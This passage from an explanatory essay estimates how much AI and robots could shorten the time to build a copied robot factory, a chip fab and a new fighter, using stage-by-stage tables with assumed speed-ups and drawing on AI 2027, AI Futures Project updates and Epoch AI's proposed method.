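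Converting buildings wouldn't be enough without more parts. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the world's car factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched over completely. But the present supply of precision gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000.

#### What the authors have changed since

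AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. These dates affect when a very fast expansion might begin, but they are little help in estimating how long a factory would then take to build.

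The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Even so, output roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group evidently still believes that industry could expand very quickly, even if governments hold AI back and it is far weaker than in the group's first scenario.

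The two camps have tried to narrow their differences, including in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will soon improve itself until it overcomes every supposed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement can't remove limits that lie outside the AI. Neither camp has published a stage-by-stage estimate of how long a factory would take to build.

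### Are fighters and carriers the right comparison?

Faster thinking would have shortened only some of the F-35's delays, which seems to support the sceptics. But a company copying an existing factory doesn't have to design an aircraft, make it lighter or prove that it works in combat. The F-35's 22 years and GAO's 11-year average for weapon programmes are therefore poor guides to how long a copied factory would take, though much better guides to a new product of similar complexity.

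Carrier delays are harder to dismiss, because the later ships of a class are near copies. The *Kennedy*'s 16 years show that having the drawings doesn't guarantee speed. But unproven equipment delayed that ship, and a crowded dock is delaying the *Doris Miller*. A copied factory would face similar delays if its machines were unproven or came from a single overloaded supplier, which is true of some fabs but few car plants.

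The carrier record also supports the optimists, because the same yard built the Nimitz class and the wartime *Essex* much faster. Steady orders probably helped with the Nimitz class, and wartime priority with the *Essex*.

However, the new factories in the optimists' own scenario, *AI 2027*, use designs "generations ahead" of existing ones instead of copying them, so their builders would have to spend time finding out which parts of the design don't work. Ford's plant in Louisville and Tesla's in Shanghai suggest that an AI in a hurry might do better to copy a mediocre factory first and improve the second one.

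### Estimating one technology at a time

To get past these arguments, Epoch AI proposes that a researcher choose one technology, define it precisely, state what AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimate how long that AI would need. The researcher can then change the assumptions and see how the estimate changes. Epoch AI prefers this to forecasting economic growth, because even an economy a hundred times larger might not have a particular technology.

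Epoch AI argues that an estimate for expert-level AI can serve as an upper limit on how long a superintelligent system would take, even if nobody can predict what that system would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop something within three years, a billion smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast.

Epoch AI also gives examples of engineers who foresaw a technology from its physics. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Even in these cases, physics could show that a design was possible but not how long it would take to develop, which depends on how many attempts fail. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and he could not have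 derived that delay from his equation.

That problem is smaller for an existing factory, because its record includes the time lost to ordinary mistakes. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, Binder's design for a very light solar farm. The same approach works, but only roughly, for more ordinary projects.

### Adding up the stages

The simplest method splits a project's critical path into stages, divides each by an assumed speed-up, and adds the results:

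*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

Each *t* is the time a stage takes today, and each *s* is how many times faster it would go. A stage that AI doesn't affect has an *s* of 1. If a project needs 10 months of design and 20 of construction, and AI makes only the design ten times faster, the total is 1 + 20 = 21 months. Even with instant design it would take 20 months, because the total can't be less than the time needed for the stages that aren't sped up.

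Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a project's time can be cut to zero and the rest can't be shortened, the project can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. Here *p* is a third, so the limit is 1.5 times.

Adding more AI workers doesn't raise *s* in proportion, because some duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as much research effort makes research only about 30 times faster (100^0.75 ≈ 32), before counting delays from physical experiments. The estimates below set *s* to at most 10 for design work and usually much less for everything else.

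### Three worked estimates

Each estimate has a low and a high version. In the low version, AI greatly improves office work, but people still do most of the building and officials decide only a little faster, if at all. The high version adds plenty of capable robots that work day and night, and governments that give the project priority.

Every speed-up in the tables is an assumption. The present-day times are round numbers based on past projects, and the division into stages is approximate.

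#### A copy of a robot factory

This factory is in a Western country and makes a robot that another plant already produces. Time is measured from when the owner decides to build until the factory reaches its planned output.

| Stage | Months today | Low speed-up (assumed) | Months | High speed-up (assumed) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, plans and permits | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Construction | 14 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 3 | 4.7 |
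| Installing and testing the line | 8 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Ramp | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 40 | | 30 | | 12 |

The high version takes about seven months from the start of construction to the first robots, which is within the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière give as the best case in China today. Factories in China already take less time to build, so AI would probably save fewer months there.

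This whole project would take eight months if the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* applied to it. Suppose the ramp could go only twice as fast, because workers or robots have to run the line to find its faults. The ramp would then take 4.5 months, and everything before it would have to take 3.5 months instead of 31, which is almost nine times as fast. A fivefold speed-up overall is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds, because it requires that no stage lag far behind.

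A shortage of parts probably wouldn't limit one factory on its own. A plant that made 10,000 humanoids a year would need only about 2% of the world's planetary gearboxes. If many such plants opened and gearbox makers expanded to supply them, the next limit would be the supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position. That limit would be reached at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

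#### A fab for an existing process

The second project is an American fab for a manufacturing process that already works elsewhere. Today's times add up to 44 months from the start of construction, about as long as TSMC took for its first fab in Arizona. The estimate includes three rounds of test wafers, each taking three months in the fab.

| Stage | Months today | Low speed-up (assumed) | Months | High speed-up (assumed) | Months |
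|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 14 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Building, until tools can move in | 20 | 1.2 | 16.7 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Installing tools | 12 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Test wafers in the fab | 9 | 1 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Analysing and correcting faults | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Total | 58 | | 46 | | 19 |

The speed-up of 1.5 for test wafers means two rounds instead of three. The wafers themselves don't move any faster.

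The high version is much faster than any project on record. Exyte's fastest example, an extension to an existing plant, took 12 months from the first foundation pile to the first tool, while the high version takes less than seven. The threefold speed-up is similar to what *The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes for many steps in chipmaking, but that is also an assumption, so it doesn't confirm this one.

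An advanced fab also needs lithography machines from ASML, whose delivery times matter more the faster the rest of the project goes. Suppose the owner orders the machines on the first day and they arrive after 15 months, the middle of the current range of 12 to 18. In the high version, the building is ready after nine months, so it stands empty for six and the total rises to 25 months. In the low version, the machines arrive well before the building is ready, so they cause no delay.

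#### A new fighter

The third project is a new system about as complex as the F-35. Its timeline runs from the development contract until the first unit can use the aircraft, which was about 14 years for the Marines' F-35. The F-35's stages overlapped, so dividing this timeline into stages is the roughest of the three divisions.

| Stage | Months today | Low speed-up (assumed) | Months | High speed-up (assumed) | Months |
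|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 60 | 3 | 20.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Building test aircraft | 24 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 3 | 8.0 |
| Flight and ground tests | 48 | 1.2 | 40.0 | 3 | 16.0 |
| Redesign after failures | 24 | 2 | 12.0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Approvals, training and spare parts | 12 | 1 | 12.0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Total | 168 | | 104 | | 35 |

The totals are about nine years and three years. Three years is not absurd for an aircraft, given that Lockheed took most of two years in the 1940s to develop the far simpler P-80 for service.

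The test flights could also physically fit into 16 months. The F-35 programme planned 10,000 hours of them, which would mean flying 625 hours a month, or about 42 for each of 15 aircraft. Faults are the harder problem, because a serious one can stop the tests until engineers have changed the aircraft, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. If testing took 32 months instead of 16, the project would take more than four years.

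### Which assumption matters most

The next table adds a version in which office work takes no time and everything else goes at today's speed. Office work here means planning, permits, design, redesign and the analysis of test wafers. Including permits is optimistic, since AI can't make an official decide.

| Project | Today | Instant office work only | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | 40 months | 31 | 30 | 12 |
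| Fab | 58 months | 41 | 46 | 19 |
| Fighter | 168 months | 84 | 104 | 35 |

If office work took no time, the fighter's lead time would halve, but the robot factory's would fall by less than a quarter. The low version's modest improvements to every stage would save at least as much time on the factory. AI without robots would therefore help much more with new and complicated products than with copies of existing plants, though the new products would still take years.

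One way to find the most important assumption is to start from the low version and raise one speed-up at a time to its high value. For the robot factory, faster construction saves the most time, seven of the 18 months that separate the low and high versions. Faster construction also saves the most for the fab, ten of 27 months. For the fighter, faster testing saves 24 of 69 months, compared with 14 for faster design and software.

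Some of these assumptions depend on each other, since robots that can put up a factory could probably install much of its equipment too. Raising the construction and installation speed-ups together saves 11 of the robot factory's 18 months and 16 of the fab's 27. How well robots can do construction work is therefore the biggest uncertainty for both plants. Permits matter less, at 4.5 months for the robot factory and seven for the fab, though a government can stop either plant by refusing a permit.

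The high version also requires many robots, which somebody has to make first. If the first factory takes 30 months and its robots help to build a second in 12, the second reaches full output after 42 months. Existing plants could supply some robots sooner, but an estimate that applies the high speed-ups from the first day leaves out the time needed to make the robots.

Adding up stages is an inside view, so it is prone to the same optimism as the students' thesis plans. Today's stage times come largely from finished projects, so they include ordinary delays, but the speed-ups assume that new methods work the first time. The early robot-built factories will probably take longer than the sum of their estimated stage times, because their builders will still be learning to use the robots.
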